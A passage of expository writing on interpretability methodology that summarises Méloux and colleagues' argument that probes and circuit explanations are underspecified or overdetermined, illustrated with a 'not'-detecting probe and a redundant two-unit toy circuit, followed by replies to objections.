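Underspecification means the data can't separate the candidates. If the word "not" appears in every false statement in a training set and in no true one, a probe that detects falsehood and a probe that detects "not" will have the same accuracy. Their outputs will differ only on new statements that break this pattern, such as "Paris is not in Spain", which is true but contains "not". The remedy is to narrow the candidates or collect data on which they differ.

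Overdetermination, by contrast, comes from redundancy in the network itself, the same redundancy that complicates ablation. Méloux and colleagues use a case like the earlier one with two units for plural subjects: A and B both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by setting everything outside it to zero and checking whether the output survives:

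| Proposed circuit | Correct on ordinary inputs? | Correct when X = 0 and A is forced to 1? | Correct when X = 0 and B is forced to 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| B alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | No | No | No |

Three circuits pass the usual test because it covers only ordinary inputs. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the correct one and leaves A and B, which are the same size. Forcing single units on shows which of the three is correct.

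Méloux and colleagues generalise this by scoring an explanation e on a stated set of questions:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e predicts),

where D measures the size of the error. Suppose the questions are one third ordinary inputs, one third with A forced to 1 and one third with B forced to 1, and X is 1 half the time. The circuit with A alone is then wrong only when B is forced on and X is 0, so its error is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The full circuit has an error of zero. Dropping questions can never reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly, so a researcher can't escape the problem by asking less.

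In a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. In work published earlier in 2025, Méloux and others searched toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, even after keeping only those that were both accurate and small. When candidates remain tied, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report all of them instead of whichever one their program happened to return. The possibility of ties also limits Lindsay's highest grade, since a confirmed prediction supports every explanation that implies it.

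### Objections to the statistical view

Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the fixes for these failures so far, such as simpler probes and random baselines, are statistical ones that researchers introduced one method at a time. This is their reply to those who would say that each failure belongs to a particular method and that better methods will fix it.

Researchers who share Olah's aim of reverse engineering may object that a network runs one particular algorithm, even if the statistics allow several. Méloux and colleagues don't dispute this, but point out that identifying that algorithm requires evidence that rules out the others. Choosing the simplest explanation often helps but fails in cases like A and B, so researchers who rely on simplicity need such evidence too.

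Bordt and colleagues would treat explanations as descriptive statistics, with no causal claims. Descriptive statistics can show which activations occur together, but they can't show that a unit carries out a certain step, because that is a claim about what would happen if someone changed the unit.

Engineers may care only whether an explanation is useful, and Méloux and colleagues sympathise with that view. Judging usefulness also requires a comparison, such as the random directions used as a control for steering.

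Their framework lets the researcher choose the questions, so a researcher could pick a set that favours a preferred explanation. They require only that the researcher state the choice, so that readers can treat it as an assumption. They also exempt exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses. Using a localizer only to list units worth testing is exploratory, but a researcher who claims that those units do something needs a null model.
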